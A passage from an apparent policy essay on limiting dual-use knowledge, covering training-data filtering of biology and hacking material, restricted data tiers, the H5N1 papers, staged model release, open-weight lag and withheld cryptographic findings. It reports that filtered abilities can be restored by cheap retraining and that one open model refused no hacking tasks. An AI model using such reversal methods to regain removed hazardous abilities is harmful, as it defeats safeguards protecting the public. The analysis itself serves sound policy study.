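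By this measure, benefit and hazard separated cleanly, and the separation was better in larger models. But the loss varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of it, while predictions for influenza's family hardly changed. In a related test, the loss tended to be greatest where the complete model had done well, so it may have been small for some viruses partly because the complete model already predicted them poorly. A developer who reported only the average loss could claim success even if predictions for the viruses that most worry officials had not changed.

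The exclusion was also cheap to reverse. Further training on the missing virus families restored nearly all the lost performance, with computing costs of less than $80 for the largest model. That excludes the cost of finding the data, most of which is public. The computing cost rose with model size, so exclusion might be a real obstacle in much larger models. In models of this size, it would stop only people who lack the skill or patience to retrain them.

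The study is limited because the team trained each version only once, used a single design, and tested predictions about proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

Other developers can also include what one developer leaves out. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses, though only 0.2% of them infect people. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* presents models whose training data include human pathogens. Both papers argue that their models pose a low risk, and the second notes that its models analyse sequences and do not generate new ones. If so, the ability these models provide is less dangerous than the one ESM3's and Evo 2's developers held back, and its relative risk, r, is below 1. However, ESM3's and Evo 2's developers had no say in how dangerous the other models would be.

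### Language models without hazardous biology

In August 2025, two groups reported on language models they had trained from scratch on filtered text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models with 6.9 billion weights, small by commercial standards. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a second program, in the final stage only, to keep harmless documents that contained listed terms. This cut the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

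They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, which concern dual-use topics but are not themselves dangerous. The unfiltered model got about 50% right, only slightly more than the 46% it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran another test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on general tests outside biology.

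The effect on useful biology is harder to judge. The team tested the models on school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. This was sensible for the experiment, but it also shows where separation becomes difficult, because a virology student and an attacker may need answers to the same questions.

The filtered models resisted up to about 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as alternatives such as unlearning. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse even this protection for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about hazardous biology. This did not reliably help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

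Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering cut a model's accuracy on hazardous questions by 33% relative to chance, with its useful abilities preserved. A summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the accuracy as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. The two descriptions fit together if the questions had four options, so that guessing would score 25%:

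(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

The filter reduced the model's above-chance performance by a third. But that performance was low to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model with extensive knowledge.

More precise filters can preserve more of a model's useful ability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced the unwanted ability by the same amount, with less loss of the ability they wanted to keep. A textbook chapter with one hazardous paragraph could stay in the training data without that paragraph.

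Outsiders know much less about commercial models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned such filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Developers have good reason not to publish a list of hazardous documents, but they could still publish scores for a small model trained with and without the filtering, as Anthropic did.

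### Kimi K3.1 Pro and general coding skill

The biology results depend partly on the subject, because hazardous facts about viruses appear in a fairly small share of the world's text. Cybersecurity is a harder test. To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

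Without the exclusion, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points on its predecessor. With it, the gain was 48 points, so about 83% of the improvement remained. The most likely explanation is that most of the improvement came from better programming ability. To find a flaw, an engineer has to follow data through a program, notice a case that its author overlooked and check whether the flaw is real. A model can learn all of this from ordinary code, bug reports and repairs. Moonshot could not have removed that material without making the model much worse at programming.

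The filter may instead have missed a lot, which the scores do not rule out. Moonshot could test this by training smaller models with increasingly strict filters and reporting each model's hacking and programming scores. If hacking ability fell only when programming ability fell too, the skills would be inseparable in practice.

A drop of 9.5 points may still hinder long attacks. In a simplified case, an attack needs ten tasks in a row, each with the success rate from the test. The model then has about a 37% chance (0.905^10) of completing all ten without the exclusion, and about a 12% chance (0.81^10) with it. But if the model can try each task twice, and its attempts are independent, the chances rise to 91% and 69%. An attacker who can keep trying therefore recovers much of the chance of success lost to the exclusion. The predecessor would have had a chance of about 1 in 65,000 with single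 attempts, so even the filtered model is far more hazardous than the one it replaced.

Troubleshooting resembles coding in this respect. The Virology Capabilities Test measures a skill that a model can learn by reading about many ordinary experiments that went wrong. A filter broad enough to remove that skill would also remove help that laboratories use every day.

General reasoning survives filtering too. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions together with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could understand them when given them. A model that can search for documents and combine them does more than an attacker could do alone, although an attacker who has already found the passage may not need much help. Chan and colleagues note that connecting a model to outside tools can make it much more capable.

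Excluding hazardous material from training data works best for narrow facts and for specialised data, such as virus sequences, that a model cannot easily reconstruct from other sources. It works poorly for coding, troubleshooting and general reasoning, because a model learns these from material that nobody wants to remove.

### Biosecurity data levels

If a biological model depends on specialised data, governments could control the data instead of relying on each developer to filter it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five biosecurity data levels for newly created data. These are separate from laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

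| Level | Example of data | What a model might learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Ordinary biology |
| 1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes | What such viruses generally look like |
| 2 | Measurements of which animals a virus can infect | How animal viruses might reach new hosts |
| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses respond to immunity or drugs | Which traits make a human virus more harmful |
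| 4 | Measurements of variants more dangerous than natural strains, from families that could cause a pandemic | How to make a pandemic virus worse |

Anyone could use level 0 data without restriction. From level 1 upwards, controls would tighten as the risk increased. They could include physical security keys, download limits, records of who used the data, and automatic alerts for unusual behaviour. At the highest levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, where they would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that someone had checked. They could not export the raw weights of a model trained there on the most hazardous material. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records in a similar way, though seldom to train large AI models.

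The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists could share the data immediately. It might also allow developers to release models more openly, because releasing a model is less risky if attackers cannot get the data needed to restore an ability the model lacks.

The proposal's main assumption is that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data. It also assumes that measurements of what a virus does matter more than its genetic sequence alone, because living cells are too complicated for a model to infer the virus's behavior from its sequence. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for the main assumption. When they removed only certain virus families from the training data, the model lost ability mostly on those families, so data on the remaining viruses had not made up for what was removed.

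Other evidence is less reassuring. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, most of the sensitive information will turn out to be in level 1, and a system that mainly protects levels 3 and 4 will protect the wrong data. Maiwald and colleagues also further trained a filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins, which no virus filter would remove. This closed 63% of its original gap with the complete model on viral proteins, although the complete model also improved with the same training. A control on viral data would slow such progress but not stop it.

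The levels would do little about existing data, since most known virus sequences are already public, but they suit experiments that nobody has done yet. Governments could begin with a few kinds of level 4 data, train small models with and without them, and restrict only the data that made a clear difference. This would take longer than drawing up a full list, but scientists would not face rules based on guesses.

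### What refusals and filters cost scientists

A filter counts as a success when a model gets worse at viral tasks, but vaccine researchers need models that are good at those tasks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up vaccine and treatment research. When Maiwald and colleagues held a model's progress on viral proteins to 36% of what it would have been, they made the model less useful to defenders as well as less hazardous. Their tests of other proteins cannot measure that loss of usefulness.

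A vaccine laboratory with a programmer can restore the ability excluded from an open model for under $80, so it loses little, but a capable attacker can do the same. The exclusion most affects biologists without programming help and similarly unskilled attackers. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many of each there are and what they would have done without it.

Evidence about refusals is thinner. In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) put 512 dual-use science questions to four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, Grok-2 refused 20% and GPT-3.5-turbo refused 10%. Mistral's open model tried to answer them all. One reason for the study was a seemingly excessive refusal to discuss chemicals that might help recycle plastic.

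But those percentages are weak evidence of the burden on most scientists today. About 86% of the questions concerned controlled substances, including pharmaceuticals, and only 9% concerned chemicals for uses such as recycling. Some were about making drugs more potent, so not every refusal was a mistake. The models are also several generations old. A better study would collect real questions from working scientists, have specialists decide which ones should be answered, and record how much time each wrong refusal wasted.

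In the examples that Noever and McKee discuss, a public NIH database gave more detail than the models did. Where that is true, a refusal may delay a chemist by only a few minutes, but it keeps almost no information from anyone willing to search.

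## Publishing, redacting or withholding

If nobody can take the hazard out of a result, the people who have the result can still choose who sees it. An editor can print a paper in full, cut some details, or refuse it. An AI developer can publish a model's weights, let people use the model on hosted servers, or keep it inside the company. Withholding lowers risk only until someone else finds the same thing, and only if defenders use the time to prepare.

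### The two H5N1 papers

In 2011 Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories each finished a study in which altered H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. The teams submitted their papers to Nature and Science in October, according to a press statement from NSABB (2012), the government's biosecurity advisory board.

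NIH had funded both studies. The board reviewed the papers before publication and in December advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. As CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* explains, the advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back. The editor of *Science* said he would cut the details only if the government had a written plan for giving them to responsible scientists who asked.

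The board's main worry was a deliberate release. Butler and Ledford (2012) reported that it also feared the details would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accident more likely. This second risk comes from readers who intend no harm. Board members publicly explained their reasons only in early February 2012, according to The Hindu's *‘Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers’* (2012). By then influenza researchers had begun their voluntary pause.

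On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including both lead scientists, journal editors and the board's acting chair. Most were influenza specialists or public-health officials. They agreed that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full, and that delaying publication would be better than publishing partial versions. Countries where H5N1 was killing people had supplied the viruses that such research depends on, and they would have had good reason to stop if American officials withheld the results from them.

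Meanwhile the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence. European Union rules control the export of technology connected with certain dangerous pathogens, and Dutch officials considered sending the manuscript to an American journal to be an export. Fouchier said at first that he would publish without a licence.

The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

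Since December, Fouchier had made it clearer that his virus was less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than news reports had suggested. The board also considered security information and unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, according to NIH's *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012). Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that his team had been able to explain how few changes the wild viruses still needed. That made the work more useful to health officials watching for those changes. The board still saw a potential for misuse in both papers, MDedge reported, but it now judged the balance of risk and benefit differently.

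Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, disputed this account. He complained in a letter to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to favour publication, which NIH denied. The 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper at least shows that the new information did not persuade a third of the members.

Fouchier eventually applied for his licence under protest, and the Dutch government granted it within days, on 27 April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about four and a half months after the board's first advice, and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after it. Erasmus University's medical centre went to court over the licence and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the judges never settled whether a scientist needs a government's permission to submit a paper.

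### Why redaction failed

The board was trying to control information that had already spread. Conference attendees knew that the experiment had worked, and co-authors, reviewers, editors and officials had read drafts. Redaction could not hide the fact that such a virus is possible. Knowing this may be as useful to a skilled virologist as some of the missing details, since it shows that months of work need not be wasted.

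The government also had no lawful way to give the details to vetted scientists. Under American export rules, anyone may freely share research once it is public, but details cut from a paper can lose that exemption. A journal could therefore publish a mutation freely, but if the mutation was cut from the paper, a scientist might need a licence to send it privately to a colleague in Indonesia. Information held by a federal agency is also open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act unless an exemption applies. Under a presidential directive of 1985, classification is the government's main means of restricting federally funded basic science, but agencies are supposed to decide on it before the research starts. Classifying these papers would also have kept them from most of the health officials who needed them.

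Someone would also have had to decide who could have access. A ministry in Vietnam, a vaccine company and a university student might all have had good reasons to ask for it, but no body had the authority to assess their requests or the means to check how they used the information. By the end of March, board members were in practice choosing between full publication and none.

These problems were hard to solve in a few months because the review came so late. By then, NIH had approved and paid for the research, scientists had made the viruses, and careers depended on the papers. A reviewer at the proposal stage could have asked for a different experiment or for an agreement on who would receive the results. The redaction failed, but the dispute improved later oversight. In March 2012 the government announced its first policy for reviewing such projects while they were under way.

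### A toxin sequence and a set of protein designs

Scientists have successfully withheld details in other cases. In October 2013 a team at California's public health department reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. Existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise it. After consulting federal agencies, the team published the discovery in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* without the toxin's genetic sequence, which it planned to release once a treatment existed.

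Other scientists found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that a standard antitoxin worked against it. By 2015 the sequence was public. In hindsight, the secrecy prevented little harm, because the toxin was less of a threat than it had seemed. It also meant that laboratories without the sequence or the strain could not easily check the alarming claim. But the team's decision was reasonable given what it knew, and it had named a condition for ending the secrecy that a laboratory test could show had been met.

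The second case began in 2023, when researchers at Microsoft asked whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss. They designed more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins on a computer and made none of them. Some of the software missed many of the variants. The researchers reported this in confidence to the software's developers and several biosecurity organisations, and most of the developers improved their software. The updated software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function.

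Science published the study in October 2025, after the repairs. The paper explains the weakness and the remedy, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and some of the software. Its staff check who an applicant for access is, where they work and what they want to do. Access to more hazardous material has stricter conditions, which IBBIS can relax if the material becomes less sensitive. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service running.

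| | H5N1 papers | Botulinum sequence | AI-designed proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people try to hold back? | Methods and specific mutations | One genetic sequence | Designs and some software |
| What would defenders do in the meantime? | Nobody had a definite plan | Find an antitoxin | Update screening software, mostly before publication |
| Who could read the details? | Nobody had authority to decide | No standing scheme for applicants | Applicants approved by IBBIS |
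| When did people plan the restriction? | After submission | Before publication | During the project |
| What happened? | Full publication within about six months | Release once an antitoxin worked | Paper public, details still restricted |

The Microsoft team had an easier problem than the influenza researchers. A few dozen companies and experts could repair most of the weakness in months with a software update, and most other readers had little need for the designs. With H5N1, the people who might use the information to protect others worked in hundreds of laboratories and health ministries, and nobody could quickly make people immune.

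The Microsoft team also had a channel with a named organisation, published conditions and a budget, which the H5N1 researchers lacked. American officials could have set up a similar channel before 2011, though export law would still have complicated it. The arrangement is too new to have much of a record. IBBIS cannot recall a file once someone has copied it, and a determined expert with the same public design tools could produce new examples. Managed access therefore protects mainly against people who could use a finished design but not make one.

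### GPT-2 and the return of full release

In February 2019, OpenAI began releasing GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in stages. Fearing that people would use it for spam and fake news, the company first released only a version with 124 million weights. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November. In the meantime, it gave the full model to a few university groups to study and watched for misuse of the smaller versions.

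On 22 August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, which they said performed about as well and cost roughly $50,000 in computing. OpenAI had published its general method, and other groups could collect similar training text from the internet. The company's delay lasted almost nine months, but anyone could download a close substitute after the first six, so the last ten weeks probably protected very little.

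OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model was probably never very dangerous. If the staged release had prevented misuse, misuse would probably have risen noticeably after the full release, and it did not. The researchers used the delay to test how well people and software could recognise the model's writing. The delay had few drawbacks, and it gave the company practice in making a decision that would become much more important.

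Today a developer usually chooses between hosting a model and releasing its weights. Hosting resembles the arrangement with IBBIS, except that customers receive answers instead of the file, and the provider can close an account. Releasing the weights resembles publishing a method in full, but the user needs much less skill. A virologist who reads a paper must still do the experiment, whereas a downloaded model does much of the work for anyone who can run it.

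### How much time withholding buys

Keeping a model's weights private delays free access to an ability until another developer publishes a model that has it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed one on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on its own index early that year.

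Hacking ability has taken longer to spread. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, the institute warned that defenders now have less time to prepare.

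Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that advances in open-weight models have made it pointless to debate restricting a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first gave only to selected organisations. The argument is right about permanent restriction, but if the organisations with early access repair important software in six months, the repairs remain useful after everyone else has a similar model.

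Attackers who switch to an open model also avoid the safeguards on hosted models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. When such a model catches up with hosted models, the same ability therefore becomes available with fewer restrictions.

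### Why the average can mislead

An average lag says little about any one hazardous ability. Suppose an index covers ten abilities, and open models are two months behind on nine of them and twelve months behind on the tenth. The average is

(9 × 2 + 12) / 10 = 3 months.

If the tenth ability is the dangerous one, withholding gains a year. In another index with the same average, open models might already match closed ones on the dangerous ability and be further behind on the others, in which case withholding gains no time. Specialised training data can produce either result. Moonshot presumably lengthened the lag in hacking when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a developer that added such material would shorten it.

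The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to questions they could see, or the two groups of tests may measure different skills. Either way, someone who reads only public scores might think an ability had spread to open models when it had not.

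Most of these comparisons also start when a closed model goes on sale, so they leave out the time the company had the ability internally. If that was five months, and an open model appears three months after the release, the company kept the ability scarce for eight months. The comparisons can also overstate the delay, because an attacker may not need the best model. If an older open model can do the job with more attempts, the useful ability is already public, however large the current gap is. A thief who copied the closed model's weights would also face no delay, and the published figures would not show it.

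The best measure for a particular decision would be the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a test of the specific ability, with similar budgets. Evaluators could record these dates for a few hazardous tasks without publishing the tasks. Until they do, three months and seven months are reasonable starting guesses, though the actual gap could be much shorter or longer.

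### Cryptography in the autumn of 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in it, and their developers published some findings and withheld others.

The first decision, to publish an attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK, was fairly easy. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and nobody relied on it yet, so publication stopped people from adopting a weak scheme without exposing a working system to attack. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, Anthropic privately told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. The company published it on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

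The next findings concerned lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, has begun to replace older systems with these. On 16 November Anthropic shared its results with outside cryptographers, who formed a panel and published their assessment when the company released the papers on 30 November. The main result is an attack on some problems built on structured lattices, which repeat a pattern to save space. For a structured component of size n, the attack takes about

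n^(log n)

steps on a quantum computer, if one ignores constants and keeps the number of components fixed. That grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had believed an attack would.

The attack does not mean that anyone can break the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so the attack's advantage for large n does not help much. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation and are still impractical. The panel nevertheless expected improvements soon, and recommended stronger settings, combinations of different schemes and standards based on more varied mathematics. Anthropic's other results strengthened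 the case for unstructured lattices.

Publishing these findings gave potential attackers a new idea, but it also let specialists test how far the idea could be taken before most of the world had finished adopting the new standards. A panel had two weeks to read the work before publication, which helped because, without its assessment, many readers would have learned only that AI had found an attack on next-generation encryption.

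Two days later, on 2 December, American officials confirmed that companies had disclosed other discoveries. Three US agencies said these affected some cryptographic systems now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). One of them, the National Security Agency, separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. He would not identify the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels.

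In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

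The government had known for longer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that in private talks since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

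### What the secrecy can achieve

The two sets of findings call for different treatment because the published attack is so far from practical use. It needs far more computation than older attacks that are themselves impractical, so specialists who know about it have a chance to strengthen the standards before anyone makes it practical. A practical attack on structured lattices could put many working systems at risk because, according to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The withheld findings also concern systems that people depend on now, and they may be closer to a working attack, because the companies thought they could plausibly build one with enough computing power. The replacement exists, and the companies say it does not share the weaknesses, but installing it everywhere will take years.

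The main argument against prolonged secrecy is that two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. If their discoveries overlap, as the joint statement suggests without confirming, a third group will probably make them too. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to migrate by the end of 2030, about four years after the warning. If a hostile government made the same discovery and could use it in one year, a system that migrated at the deadline would still be exposed for about three years. Faster migration would shorten that period more than secrecy can.

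Neither can protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If a hospital changes its encryption in 2027, it protects only the records it sends from then on. A thief who copied records in 2025 could still read them once a working attack exists.

A vague warning also does harm. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts told businesses there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they should still move quickly to new algorithms. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week in which cryptocurrencies fell sharply, cybersecurity shares rose and even specialists struggled to judge the danger. One official felt it necessary to say that people did not need to hoard food. The officials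 also told adversaries that a search for weaknesses would succeed, much as Fouchier, in his conference talk, had told virologists what was possible. They had to say something to make organisations act, but they could have issued one agreed statement on 2 December instead of several over four days.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports withholding details of an attack on systems in use while people assess and repair the damage. She objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of companies (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. A company that stops looking for weaknesses learns later which systems to replace, and its rivals may keep looking. The case for a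 pause is stronger if the companies cannot protect their models and findings from theft, since their research would then help the people it was meant to forestall.

The NSA is considering further rules, which could include security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limits on what commercial users can ask AI models to do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Clearances would give vetted readers access, but they would exclude most of the world's academic cryptographers, who are best placed to say whether the replacements are sound. The lattice panel is a better model for part of this task. A small group with varied nationalities and no stake in either company could read the withheld findings in confidence and say publicly how urgent the move is.

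### Weighing help to defenders against help to attackers

Defenders and attackers read the same paper, so an editor or a company should ask which group can act on it first. Exposure is the number of months when attackers have a working method and a system remains unprotected. If the finder publishes the details, exposure is the time defenders need to protect the system minus the time attackers need to use the method. If the finder withholds the details and gives only a warning, defenders need longer, but attackers have to find the method themselves before they can use it. Exposure is then the difference between those two times.

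Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need one month to use a published weakness and defenders who have all the details need six months to repair it. Publication then leads to 6 − 1 = 5 months of exposure. Defenders who get only a warning need ten months. If attackers would take eight months on their own, withholding the details leads to 10 − 8 = 2 months of exposure and is clearly better. If they would take only three, withholding leads to 7 months and is worse. The two options break even if attackers would take five months, which is within the range of recent estimates of the open-weight gap, so a small error in estimating how long attackers would take can reverse the decision.

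Sharing the details with the people who make the repairs can improve on both options. If that lets defenders finish in seven months, exposure falls to zero when attackers need eight months and to four months when attackers need three. But if each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 10 readers and 40% with 50. This favours sharing with a few software suppliers, as Microsoft did, and makes the method less attractive for results like those on H5N1, which hundreds of laboratories might want to use.

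AI has also shortened the time attackers need. An October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published only the corrected code, as open projects normally do, but that was enough to reveal the fault. Closing the code permanently would be a poor response, because open code lets volunteers find and repair faults that a company might miss. Developers could instead hide security repairs until the update is ready and release both on the same day.

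These considerations suggest an order for the decision.

1. **Can someone else soon get the same result?** If a capable adversary would need only weeks, secrecy buys very little and the finder should concentrate on a fast warning. If it would take years, there is time to consider the other two questions. The finder should ask rivals and outside experts, since people tend to overestimate how original their own work is.
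2. **Is there a defence, and how long will it take to put in place?** A finder who can help to build one has a reason to wait, with a date or a test for ending the wait. If defenders need the details to build anything at all, withholding them from everyone can do more harm than good.
3. **Is there a workable channel for the readers who need the details?** It should have legal authority, known conditions for entry and someone to hear complaints. Without one, the real choice is usually between full publication and a short delay for everybody.

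The H5N1 papers would have failed the third question in December 2011, and recognizing this then would have saved the board several months of work on a redaction that nobody could carry out. GPT-2 failed the first question within six months. The protein designs passed the second and third. They also did reasonably well on the first, because few outsiders had both the skill and a reason to repeat them.

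A developer has to answer all three questions before it releases a model's weights, because it cannot resume the delay afterwards. If testers find a hazardous ability that no open model yet has, the developer can host the model while suppliers repair the software or physical defences that the ability threatens, and set a date to reconsider release. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no such date for their cryptographic findings. They could commit to publishing them once the main browsers, banks and software suppliers have moved to the new standards, or earlier if another group finds the same weaknesses. Cryptographers would then know they could eventually check the work.

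## Controlling who gets access and the later steps to harm

Someone who has read a dangerous method may still need a microbe, a length of DNA or a capable AI model to carry it out. Suppliers of these can ask who their customers are and what they want. Such controls do not restrict the knowledge itself. They work best when there are few suppliers and no easy substitute. Most of the burden falls on honest customers.

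### Registered laboratories and cleared people

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory microbes. He had told the supplier that his home was a laboratory. The supplier's staff became suspicious only when Harris called to complain about the delivery and described his planned experiments (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prevented him from owning them, so prosecutors charged him with fraud, and he pleaded guilty.

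Congress ordered new rules the following year for anyone who shipped or received certain dangerous pathogens. Morse, then a government scientist, helped design them. A laboratory that already had a pathogen and never shipped it did not have to register. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores caused 22 cases of the disease and five deaths. When the FBI asked which laboratories held the bacterium, officials probably had only an incomplete list. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and to pathogens that infect animals or crops.

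A laboratory must now register before it holds any select agent, and federal inspectors can visit it. Everyone must pass a government security check, including fingerprinting, before getting access. The law excludes fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people convicted of serious crimes and several other groups. Officials also approve and track every shipment. By the end of 2012, the system covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people. Laboratories that hold any of the 13 most dangerous agents need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing checks on their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the system is still the only federal biosafety and biosecurity programme with enforceable legal penalties.

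Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010. One of 3,412 transfers was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the package. That is a good record, but thefts would be rare even without the rules. If 400 facilities operated throughout those seven years, zero thefts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one every two or three years across all of them. Laboratories can also report only the thefts they notice. Harris's purchase is better evidence that the rules help, because today a supplier could not lawfully send plague bacteria to an unregistered address.

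The rules offer less protection against people who already have permission. The Justice Department traced the 2001 spores to a federal laboratory and blamed Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax. C. J. Peters, a virologist who knew him, told Scientific American that he doubted closer screening would have identified Ivins as a danger. Many select agents also live in soil or animals, where a trained microbiologist could find them. The rules are much more useful for smallpox, which no longer circulates. They also cover synthetic DNA, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that for viruses they cover only whole genomes. Shorter hazardous sequences therefore need a different control.

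### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

In the best-known study of the rules' effect on science, published in 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues examined papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after 2002. They recorded who wrote the papers, which institutions worked together and how much federal money the research received. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, for comparison. They also interviewed scientists.

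In both fields, scientists published more papers each year, new authors joined, and the number of institutions rose. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) lists several feared effects that did not appear: American scientists did not leave en masse, research did not retreat to a few gatekeeper institutions, and the US Army collaborated more than before, not less. But authors left select-agent research faster than they had previously, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

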